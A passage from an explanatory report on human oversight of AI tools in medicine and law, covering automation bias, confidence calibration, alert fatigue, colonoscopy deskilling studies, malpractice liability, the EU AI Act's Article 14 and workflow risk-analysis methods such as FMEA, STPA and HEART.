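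Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming a skin condition from a photograph. The AI raised their accuracy by 21.5 points, and accuracy barely fell when the AI was wrong. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time without the AI, so their accuracy could not fall much. Accuracy also stays the same when the AI leads a doctor to replace one wrong diagnosis with another.

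On the same task, 320 medical students deferred to the AI more than these physicians did, which is better evidence that expertise helps. The physicians gained most from the prediction alone and least from the language model's explanation, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Specialists may benefit more from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were more accurate with explanations than with an AI's predictions alone, and the benefit did not depend on their experience. Dermatologists can compare a feature named in an explanation with the image, which may make the prediction easier to check. But average accuracy can also rise because they accept more correct predictions, even if they don't catch any more wrong ones.

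In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling lay users beforehand where a system is weak helps them judge when to trust it. They asked 418 people in the UK to rate a skin-cancer AI's predictions on 15 images. One group learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the prediction a lot. Compared with a group that saw no examples, this had a small and inconsistent effect on how well people's case-by-case ratings matched the AI's performance, and no reliable effect on their trust in the system as a whole.

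The match depended much more on which images people saw than on what they had learned beforehand. Their ratings did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because they never learned the correct diagnoses. Ventura and colleagues measured only trust and estimated accuracy, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the disclosure would have changed what people did with a wrong prediction.

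### Confidence scores

A confidence score is an estimate of the probability that an output is right. The score is calibrated if, among all the outputs with a score of 80%, about 80% are right, and likewise for every other value:

P(output is right | score = s) = s

A calibrated score can be useless for finding errors. If a tool is right on 80% of scans and displays "80%" on every one, its scores are calibrated, but they don't help a radiologist decide which scans to check. To help her find errors, the score must usually be lower on wrong outputs than on right ones.

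Good overall calibration, like high average reliability, can hide poor performance on unusual cases. If a tool gives 1,000 scans a score of 90% and is right on 900 of them, it might still be right on only 26 (52%) of the 50 scans in that set that are distorted by metal implants. Developers can test calibration separately for the groups they think of, but a hospital may have patients who belong to none of those groups.

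Ventura and colleagues' skin-cancer display dealt with this by showing a reliability score alongside its melanoma score. The melanoma score measured how strongly the AI favoured melanoma, and the reliability score measured how closely the image resembled those the AI was trained on. One image scored 98 out of 100 for melanoma but only 11 for reliability. A user who saw only the melanoma score would have had no warning that the image differed from the training images.

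Language models can also state their confidence in words or numbers, but these statements are generated text and may not match how often the models are right. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* notes that models may systematically overestimate their accuracy on medical questions. *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research* tested models on breast tissue images and found an average confidence of 67.6 in a condition where they were right only about half the time. Their confidence was almost the same whether they were right or wrong, so it could not have helped anyone find the errors.

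How a model expresses uncertainty affects how much users rely on it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025), Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues explain that people may mistake a model's fluent, confident style for reliability. For *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine expressed uncertainty in the first person, participants agreed with it less and answered more accurately. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

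Expressions of uncertainty help people find errors only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. A chatbot that adds "I may be wrong" to every answer will make people more suspicious of its right answers too.

### A traffic light for AI advice

A model's own confidence may be a poor guide, but other models can assess its output. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 physicians trained in AI, who worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

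Half the physicians saw the recommendations alone. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. According to the trial's registered plan, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average rating determined the light's colour.

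| Colour | Average confidence of the three models |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests |
| Orange | Above that accuracy but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Graders did not know which group each physician was in. If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it would be about 15 points on each.

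The reported result doesn't separate the effects of the two cues, test accuracy and the traffic light. It also doesn't separate cases with right and wrong recommendations, so it can't show whether the cues raised acceptance of right recommendations more than wrong ones. The traffic light was more likely to help physicians tell the two apart, because it could point to an error in a particular case. The test accuracy was the same for every case, so it could only make physicians more or less suspicious in general.

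Simply asking doctors to judge the AI's advice may achieve less. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, a small study in Japan, ten physicians had to judge whether an AI's list of diagnoses was right before giving their own answer. They judged the list correctly 61.5% of the time. Their own diagnoses were right 41.5% of the time, compared with 46% for ten physicians who did not have to judge the list, but the difference was not statistically significant. Unlike the traffic light, having to judge the list gave physicians no new evidence about the case.

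### When the warning is wrong

A traffic-light rating can also show green for a wrong recommendation. This is more likely when the models providing the ratings share the weaknesses of the model they are rating, and in the physician trial GPT-5.1 rated advice from a model in its own family. The trial also used deliberately inserted errors, which the rating models might spot more easily than mistakes they would make themselves.

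The harm from a false green light depends on how much people relax when they see it. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of a tool's errors without any light. With the light, she catches 90% of errors marked red but only 20% of those marked green. If the light turns red on 80 of 100 errors, she catches 72 of those and four of the other 20, or 76 in all. If it turns red on only 50, she catches 45 of those and ten of the rest, or 55 in all, fewer than the 60 she would catch without it. Under these assumptions, the light helps her catch more errors only if it flags more than about 57% of them.

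Even a light that passes this threshold changes which errors the reviewer misses. When it flags 80 of the 100 errors, the reviewer misses 24, and 16 of those have a green light. Anyone who later audits only the red cases would find at most 8 of the 24 missed errors.

### Alert fatigue

Another problem is that false alarms make up a larger share of warnings as the tool becomes more accurate. Suppose a warning light turns red on 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones. If the tool is wrong 10% of the time, 1,000 outputs produce 170 red lights, and 80 of them (47%) mark real errors. If the tool is wrong only 1% of the time, 1,000 outputs produce 107 red lights, and only eight mark real errors. The light is just as good at telling wrong outputs from right ones, but the user now sees about 12 false alarms for every real one.

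People who get many unhelpful warnings tend to stop responding to them, which is known as alert fatigue. The best-known examples come from hospital prescribing software that predates today's AI. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many of these overrides may have been right, but a doctor who is used to dismissing false alarms may also dismiss real ones.

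Repeated warnings may contribute more to alert fatigue than the total amount of work does. In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (2017), Ancker and colleagues reported that primary care clinicians became less likely to accept reminders as they received more of them, especially repeated ones for the same patient. They found no evidence that workload by itself had this effect. A hospital could therefore start by removing repeats, since the software would still flag the same distinct problems. Requiring stronger evidence of an error before showing a warning would reduce false alarms, but it would leave more real errors unmarked.

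The physicians in the traffic-light trial saw only six recommendations in a single session, half of them wrong, so they had little chance to tire of warnings. Prompts that work in a pilot can also fail in a larger trial. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* describes non-AI prompts that encouraged clinicians to follow a prescribing guideline for older people with diabetes. In a pilot at two clinics, the share of care that followed the guideline rose by about 5.1 percentage points, but the full randomised trial found no effect.

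## Skill, working conditions and responsibility

A warning can prompt a doctor to look again, but she still has to recognise the problem. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools draw boxes around suspicious spots on the screen. If a tool leaves an adenoma unmarked, finding it depends entirely on the endoscopist's skill.

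An endoscopist's skill at finding adenomas that an AI tool misses could weaken without anyone noticing. Suppose the tool marks 900 of 1,000 adenomas and the endoscopist finds 70 of the other 100, so together they miss 30. If she gets used to the tool and later finds only 50 of the unmarked ones, they miss 50. Misses have risen by two-thirds, but the joint detection rate has fallen only from 97% to 95%. To see the change clearly, the hospital would have to test her without the tool.

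### Colonoscopy in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for a loss of this kind at four Polish centres. The centres introduced a detection tool in late 2021 as part of a trial, then used it on some days and not others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the tool arrived with 648 done on days without AI in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

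| | Before AI | After, with AI off | After, with AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Share in which the endoscopist found an adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Unassisted adenoma detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, the endoscopists would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients. The number of advanced adenomas (those most likely to become cancer) found per examination did not change.

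A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, and more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the data did not include how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which could significantly affect how much they found.

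The centres also became much busier, with total examinations rising from 795 to 1,382. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. Busier endoscopists may have worked faster or been more tired, and patients from the waiting lists may have differed from earlier ones in ways nobody recorded.

A comparison group would have helped show how much of the six-point fall was due to AI. If the rate at similar centres without AI had fallen from 28% to 24% over the same months, four of the six points would probably have had other causes.

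Even if AI caused the whole fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. People with 28 years' experience are unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the endoscopists became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without AI. The paper cites an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when a detection tool was on. Someone who gets used to waiting for the tool to draw a box may keep searching less thoroughly when the tool is off. That would harm patients just as much as lost skill, but it might be easier to reverse.

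If AI does lower unassisted detection, that also affects how to interpret trials of the tools. In the table, AI appears to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but both figures are below the 28.4% recorded before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues think some randomised trials may have overstated AI's benefit for this reason. Zhou replies that this claim is hard to support without checking whether the endoscopists in each trial's comparison group had already been using AI.

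### Colonoscopy in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison, planned in advance, that followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and together they performed 5,013 colonoscopies. Before the trial, the seven inexperienced endoscopists had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and the six experienced ones more than 1,000. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) measuring 5 mm or more.

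| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they were using it. Their detection rate afterwards still looks higher than at the start, but they were also seeing older patients and fewer with inflammatory bowel disease. Adjusting for such differences removed almost all of the increase. The experienced endoscopists' rate did not change significantly in any phase. Three of them found fewer polyps after using AI than before, and three found more.

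The trial is good evidence against a large, lasting loss of skill, but it can't rule out a moderate one. Its margins of error allow for a fall of about five percentage points in either group. Some inexperienced endoscopists did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase. Their last examinations came an average of 17 months after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss.

The Polish and Norwegian results differ, but both could be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear after AI is removed. On average, the experienced Norwegians' last examinations came about four months after their examinations with AI, which would have given a habit time to fade.

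The studies also counted different growths. The Polish figures include adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian ones leave out polyps smaller than 5 mm. In a randomised trial described by Sánchez, AI's benefit was mostly in adenomas smaller than 10 mm, many of them 5 mm or less. If endoscopists come to depend on AI mainly for the smallest growths, the effect would appear only in the Polish figures. The unchanged number of advanced adenomas in Poland fits this explanation, though nobody has tested it.

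A third possibility is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the tool enough to become dependent on it, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. Sánchez's review, which does not discuss the Norwegian trial, concludes that the evidence so far doesn't establish how large or lasting such effects are.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Both studies followed people who had already learned to do colonoscopies without AI, so they cannot show what happens to someone who uses it from their first day. Such a trainee might do well with the tool but never learn to find what it misses. The same could be true of child-welfare screeners hired after Allegheny County introduced its risk score.

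A before-and-after study can't detect this, because trainees have no earlier performance to compare with. Researchers would need to randomly assign beginners to train with or without AI and test both groups without it. Good results during training would not be enough. The inexperienced Norwegians found more with AI but showed no lasting improvement after it was removed.

An experienced endoscopist who has become less thorough might notice that she is finding less than she used to, and might recover with practice. Someone who never learned the skill needs teaching and has no past performance to compare with. AI-free days may not be enough for either of them. The Polish endoscopists did almost half of their later examinations without AI, and their unassisted detection was still lower than before.

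### Whether the job leaves room to check

Even a skilled reviewer can be unable to check anything, because their capacity to do so depends largely on how the employer organises the work. Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that laws require a person to be present without ensuring that the person can oversee the system.

Time per case is the simplest constraint. Suppose a radiologist reads 80 scans in an eight-hour shift, or one every six minutes. Her hospital buys an AI tool and raises the number to 120, which leaves four minutes each. If reading a scan properly takes five minutes, she has time for 96 scans and none for the other 24, but she still signs all 120.

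An overseer also needs the authority to overrule the tool. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that disregards the overseer's actions by default. An overseer may also have formal authority that takes too long to use. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a five-minute form, a radiologist who doubts ten outputs in a shift needs 50 minutes to act on those doubts. The Allegheny screeners faced a similar obstacle when they needed a supervisor's approval to close a case labelled mandatory.

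Giving a reviewer time and authority achieves little if she has no independent information. Htin gives the example of a tool that detects tumours from patterns people can't see. A clinician can't verify its answer by looking at the same image, however long she takes. A biopsy or a later scan might settle the matter, but either would burden the patient and often come too late for the first decision. If no such evidence is available in time, her approval adds no evidence that the tool is right.

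Employers can also discourage people from catching errors by setting targets that reward agreement. Suppose a hospital investigates anyone who overrules a tool on more than 5% of cases, and the tool is wrong on 8%. A perfect reviewer would overrule it on 8% and face an investigation. To stay within the limit, she would have to let through at least three errors in every 100 cases. A manager might introduce such a rule to stop staff from overruling correct answers, but the limit counts justified overrides as well as mistaken ones.

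### Malpractice and the cost of disagreeing

The threat of a lawsuit can make people more careful. In American negligence law, courts often use the Learned Hand formula, which Htin applies to AI. Someone is negligent if they omit a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

If a second look costs $10 of a radiologist's time and has a one in 10,000 chance of preventing a $500,000 loss, it is worth $50 on average, and skipping it is negligent. Htin points out that B, the cost of the precaution, is hard to define when nobody knows how a person could have checked the system. Courts may then infer in hindsight, from the accident itself, that someone failed to take a precaution.

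Jurors may also treat the AI's answer as evidence of what the doctor should have seen. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), an Axios report, describes experiments led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University, the main one published in NEJM AI in June 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in invented cases against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a sign of lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied whether an AI was involved, whether it had found the abnormality, and whether jurors learned how often it made mistakes.

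| Version of the brain-bleed case | Jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears were wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung-cancer case, 78.7% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Telling jurors the AI's error rate helped the radiologist in this case too, according to Bettelheim, because it reduced the impression that the AI must be right. The six-point gap between using no AI and using one that also missed the bleed could be due to chance, since only about 1,300 people were divided among five groups.

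The radiologist was wrong in every version of the experiment, so it measured the penalty for *wrongly* disagreeing with AI. A radiologist who rightly dismisses a false alarm gives the patient no reason to sue. But when she decides, she doesn't know whether the AI is wrong, so the safest course for her is to agree or order another test. *Radiologist burnout* adds that some hospitals permanently store AI findings with the images, so a lawyer could later find the disagreement.

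In signal detection terms, this legal risk raises how much evidence a radiologist needs before she overrules a flag, so she will accept more of the AI's false alarms. Bernstein worries about "defensive medicine", in which doctors order follow-up scans mainly to protect themselves, which costs money and makes patients anxious. Some of these scans will be worthwhile, since even a 2% chance of a brain bleed may justify one. The problem is the scans that doctors would not have ordered for the patient's sake.

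How a radiologist uses AI affects how likely jurors are to side with an injured patient. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a later experiment in which 282 people, acting as jurors, read about a radiologist who dismissed an AI's correct flag of a bleed. The patient then received a drug that is dangerous for someone with a bleed, and suffered permanent brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% of jurors sided with the patient. When the radiologist had also read it before seeing that result, 52.9% did, although the mistake and the injury were the same.

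That result gives doctors a legal reason to form their own view first. However, AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* notes that this takes longer. An employer who sets the number of scans per shift may not allow the extra time. According to AJMC (2026), it is also not known whether a second reading would protect a doctor when the AI has missed the abnormality too.

These jurors read short summaries, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and argue with one another. Real verdicts could provide better evidence, but there are few to study because most malpractice cases settle out of court, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Mock juries are still relevant to settlements, because both sides bargain based on what they expect a jury to do. Earlier experiments by Tobia and colleagues also suggest that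 agreeing with AI is the safer choice. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports that jurors in those experiments were surprisingly favourable to doctors' use of AI in personalised treatment.

The American Medical Association, which represents US doctors, called in November 2026 for laws that shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations. A shield would reduce the pressure on clinicians to agree with AI. But if it covered clinicians who accept wrong outputs without reviewing them, it would remove one of their reasons to check.

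### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator similarly limits the damage to the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

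Htin's main example is the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe. Uber settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. But the operator was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The example fits Elish's idea only in part. The operator could have prevented the crash if she had been watching the road, so she bears some responsibility. But the criminal case punished only her, the last person who could have prevented the death, and not the people at Uber whose decisions about crew, braking and supervision months earlier had made it more likely.

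The radiologist with no time for 24 of her 120 scans fits better. If the tool makes an error in one of them, she will look careless because she signed off on it, even though a staffing decision caused the problem. Htin describes a similar trap for social workers who use predictive algorithms. They face blame for ignoring the data if they overrule the system and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

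People seem inclined to blame the person closest to the decision. Johns Hopkins researchers quoted by Bettelheim wrote in JAMA Health Forum that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people see the operator as controlling the technology. They noted that people consistently held physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. Radiologists were divided in a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, where 41% expected the radiologist to carry legal responsibility for harm involving AI and another 41% preferred to share it with the manufacturer.

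Htin would place more of the burden on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose a developer could spend $200,000 on a feature that makes errors easy to spot, and without it 500 clinics would each spend $5,000 a year on extra checking. Together the clinics would spend $2.5 million a year, so the developer should pay for the feature. Htin proposes that courts presume a developer negligent after an unexplained harm unless it can show that it followed a recognised risk-management standard. Employers would have a separate duty to design the work around what people can do and to train staff for the system's failures.

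This would give companies a reason to fix problems that an individual user can't. But a developer could follow a standard, keep the paperwork and still sell a tool whose errors nobody can detect.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act assigns duties to companies and employers before anything goes wrong. Article 14 applies to systems that the law classes as high-risk, which according to the European Commission's *AI Act* include CV-sorting software, exam scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* and BAUER GROUP's *Human Oversight* set out what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

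- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can exempt police and border authorities on the grounds that this check is disproportionate, so the rule might not have helped in a case like that of Angela Lipps, whom police arrested after a facial-recognition lead.

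*EU AI Act human oversight* explains that Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A hospital that appoints an overseer but doesn't let her overrule the tool would therefore break the law.

The AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but it does not require anyone to show that overseers accept fewer wrong outputs. Awareness may not be enough, since wrong recommendations still misled physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that courts would find the awareness requirement hard to enforce, and that the law's focus on providers neglects the design and working context that cause the bias. For example, a warning about over-reliance in a provider's manual would not give more time to a radiologist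 who has four minutes per scan.

None of these duties is binding yet. Rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the date the amending law took effect. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act containing Articles 14 and 26.

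| Type of high-risk system | Date from which the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, exam scoring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

These dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. It explains that lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, and the rest were still in development. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the delay did not change the oversight duties.

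### Green's objection

Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, argues that rules like Article 14 can do harm. Green reviewed 41 policy documents from around the world and found that many rely on human oversight or discretion to make algorithms acceptable. But experiments suggest that people often can't do what these policies expect. They accept wrong outputs, overrule right ones, and don't reliably do better than the system alone.

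If that is so, an oversight rule fails to protect people and can also help an agency justify a system the public would otherwise reject, by claiming that a person will catch its mistakes. That person can also take the blame when a mistake gets through. Green therefore wants institutions to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on oversight as a safeguard.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed. In some studies, operators caught automated systems' errors, and researchers are learning what helps them do so. The Allegheny case supports this reply, though the screeners had independent information and years of practice that many overseers lack. Their success shows that oversight can work under good conditions, which is compatible with Green's view that nobody should assume it works.

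Their other reply is that three of their conditions for effective oversight (power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge, and self-control) are also enough to make a person morally responsible. An organisation that gives its overseer no time or information therefore can't claim that she protects the public or fairly blame her when she fails to. On this account, the moral crumple zone is a sign that the oversight was never effective.

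Defenders of the AI Act can add that it demands *effective* oversight, so having a powerless person sign everything would not satisfy it. Whether this answers Green depends on enforcement. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests don't easily apply to requirements such as awareness of automation bias. If inspectors check only that a hospital has named and trained an overseer, Green's objection still holds.

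The objection is most convincing where errors leave no visible sign or people have too little time to respond. It is weaker for a lawyer who can look up every citation before filing. Under Green's condition, a hospital, for example, would have to show before using an AI tool that its radiologists can catch the tool's errors at the number of scans per shift it plans to give them.

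## Assessing the risk of a workflow before and after deployment

A hospital can't tell from an AI tool's accuracy whether its radiologists will catch the tool's errors. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 head scans a year, 1,000 of which show a bleed. An AI tool flags 950 of the bleeds and wrongly flags 540 of the 9,000 clear scans, so it is right on 94.1% of scans. Flagged scans move to the front of the radiologists' queue. The table shows how many bleeds the radiologists would miss in three invented workflows.

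| Workflow | Missed, of the 950 bleeds the tool can flag | Missed, of the 50 it can't | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| AI, with a full reading of every scan | 19 | 5 | 24 |
| AI, with a quick reading of unflagged scans | 19 | 35 | 54 |

The tool is equally accurate in both AI workflows, but one halves the number of missed bleeds and the other increases it, compared with the hospital's results without AI. Accuracy also doesn't measure delay. The scans with the 50 unflagged bleeds wait behind the flagged scans, so a patient may get treatment too late even if the radiologist reads the scan correctly.

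### Writing down who catches what

The oversight template of Gaube and colleagues is for recording who is supposed to deal with such errors. Users describe the task, the AI system, the people and the organisation, and then up to three levels of oversight. For each level, they write down how the overseers monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. In the version for head scans, the reporting radiologist corrects individual results. Senior radiologists and safety staff look for patterns across cases and can suspend the tool, while compliance officers and regulators enforce the rules.

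Filling in the form can expose gaps in oversight. If the tool starts missing more bleeds after a scanner upgrade, a radiologist who sees one or two of the misses can't recognise a trend, so someone else must collect the results and have the authority to act on them. In a hiring example, filling it in showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

The template records responsibilities but doesn't measure how well anyone carries them out. Its developers did not validate it against outcomes. They also completed the examples themselves, so it is unclear whether a hospital's own staff would find the same gaps.

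### Hazard analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through a workflow step by step and lists the ways each step could fail. The team scores each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how often it occurs, and how hard it is to detect before it does harm. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number. The rows below use failures that Gaube and colleagues list for head-scan tools, but the scores are invented.

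| Failure | Effect | Existing control | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool leaves a bleed unflagged in a patient who has had brain surgery | Scan waits in the queue and gets a quick reading | Radiologist reads every scan | 9 | 4 | 7 | 252 |
| Scan never reaches the tool's server | Queue shows no flag, which looks like an all-clear | Radiologist reads every scan | 9 | 3 | 9 | 243 |

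The second failure is easy to fix by marking such scans "not analysed". The first is harder, and its score depends heavily on a guess. The 7 for detection assumes that radiologists often miss bleeds the tool hasn't flagged. A team that trusted radiologists more might choose 3, which would cut the risk priority number from 252 to 108 without any change to the workflow.

Multiplying the severity, occurrence and detection scores can also hide serious risks. A failure that might kill a patient once in several years (severity 10, occurrence 2) gets the same number as one that might waste a minute every day (severity 2, occurrence 10) if their detection scores are equal.

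The FDA, the US medical device regulator, suggests failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) or fault tree analysis for identifying tasks in which a user's mistake could cause serious harm. A fault tree starts with the harm and traces it back to its possible causes. For example, a patient's bleed might go untreated because the AI tool and the radiologist both missed it, because the radiologist dismissed a correct flag, or because nobody acted on a correct report.

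Multiplying the probabilities of two failures gives the chance of both happening only if the failures are independent. The tool misses 5% of bleeds, and so do radiologists working without it, so if their misses were independent, both would miss 0.25%, or two or three bleeds a year. In the table of workflows, both miss five bleeds even with a full reading, because some bleeds are hard for everyone to see. With a quick reading they both miss 35, because the absence of a flag has changed how the radiologist looks.

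Analysts can use systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to find possible accidents in which no component fails. For example, a tool may sort a radiologist's queue as designed, and the radiologist may follow it, while a patient with a faint bleed waits three hours. Analysts map who controls what and what feedback each controller gets, then consider four ways each action could be unsafe.

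| Type of unsafe action | Example for the radiologist |
|---|---|
| Not taking a necessary action | Doesn't alert the neurosurgeons to a bleed |
| Taking an action that causes a hazard | Signs a report of "no bleed" when there is one |
| Acting too early, too late or in the wrong order | Reads an unflagged scan after the patient has deteriorated |
| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | Stops searching after confirming the flagged bleed and misses a second one |

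The analysts also ask why a competent radiologist might do each of these things. She might sign a false all-clear because she thinks the tool has analysed a scan that never reached it. The analysts can ask the same questions about the manager who sets the number of scans per shift. STPA doesn't estimate how often any of this will happen and, like FMEA, it can find only what the analysts think of.

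### Estimating human error

Human reliability analysis estimates the probability that a person will make a particular mistake. Engineers developed it largely for nuclear power and other process industries. In one method, HEART, the analyst chooses a base probability for a general type of task and adjusts it for each condition that makes errors more likely:

error probability = base probability × [(maximum multiplier − 1) × share of the effect that applies + 1]

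HEART gives a base error probability of 0.09 for a fairly simple task that someone does quickly or with little attention. A shortage of time can multiply this by up to 11. If the analyst judges that 30% of that effect applies, the estimate is 0.09 × (10 × 0.3 + 1), or 0.36.

An older method, THERP, has a table for people who check someone else's work. It gives a 10% chance that a checker with written materials will miss an error in a routine task, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 50%. THERP also accounts for one failure making another more likely. If a person would otherwise fail with probability p, that probability rises after an earlier failure to (1 + 6p)/7 under "moderate" dependence and (1 + p)/2 under "high" dependence.

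The breast-screening experiment with ten NHS readers gives a rough check on these formulas. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers missed about 29% without its prompts and 61% with them. The formula for high dependence predicts 65%, which is close, but the one for moderate dependence predicts 39%. An analyst who had to choose between them before seeing the results could easily have chosen the wrong one.

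THERP's figures may not transfer to AI review because they describe tasks such as reading gauges and checking valves, where the correct state is usually clear. How often people miss an AI error depends strongly on what the error looks like. In the paediatric discharge trial, clinicians caught most unsupported additions but missed most wrongly expanded abbreviations. A software update can also change which errors the tool makes. THERP's tables can help a hospital compare workflow designs, but they are a poor substitute for measuring how often its own reviewers miss errors.

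### Rating the people

*AI_TAF* (2025) describes a risk framework that rates the team responsible for an AI system. An assessor calculates the risk by multiplying scores for the likelihood of a threat, its impact and the system's vulnerability to it. The assessor also completes a questionnaire about the team's qualities, including responsibility, collaboration and technical proficiency. If the team's rating is medium or better, the risk falls by one level, for example from high to medium; otherwise, it rises by one level. The assessor can also compare the team's rating with the sophistication of likely attackers.

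A small difference between teams can therefore cause a large difference in adjusted risk. Two hospitals might use the same tool at the same initial risk level, with one team just above the medium threshold and the other just below it. Their adjusted risks would differ by two levels even if their radiologists missed the same number of bleeds.

The questionnaire measures an assessor's opinion of a team, not how many AI errors its members catch. The AI-trained physicians in Pakistan would probably have scored well on technical proficiency, but wrong advice still misled them. The framework's developers call the scoring heuristic and leave validation to future work. Their only worked example is a customer-service chatbot for a small web shop. In *trustSense*, Kioskli, Fotis and colleagues (2025) introduced a related questionnaire that scores how mature an organisation's oversight practices are.

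### Testing with planted errors

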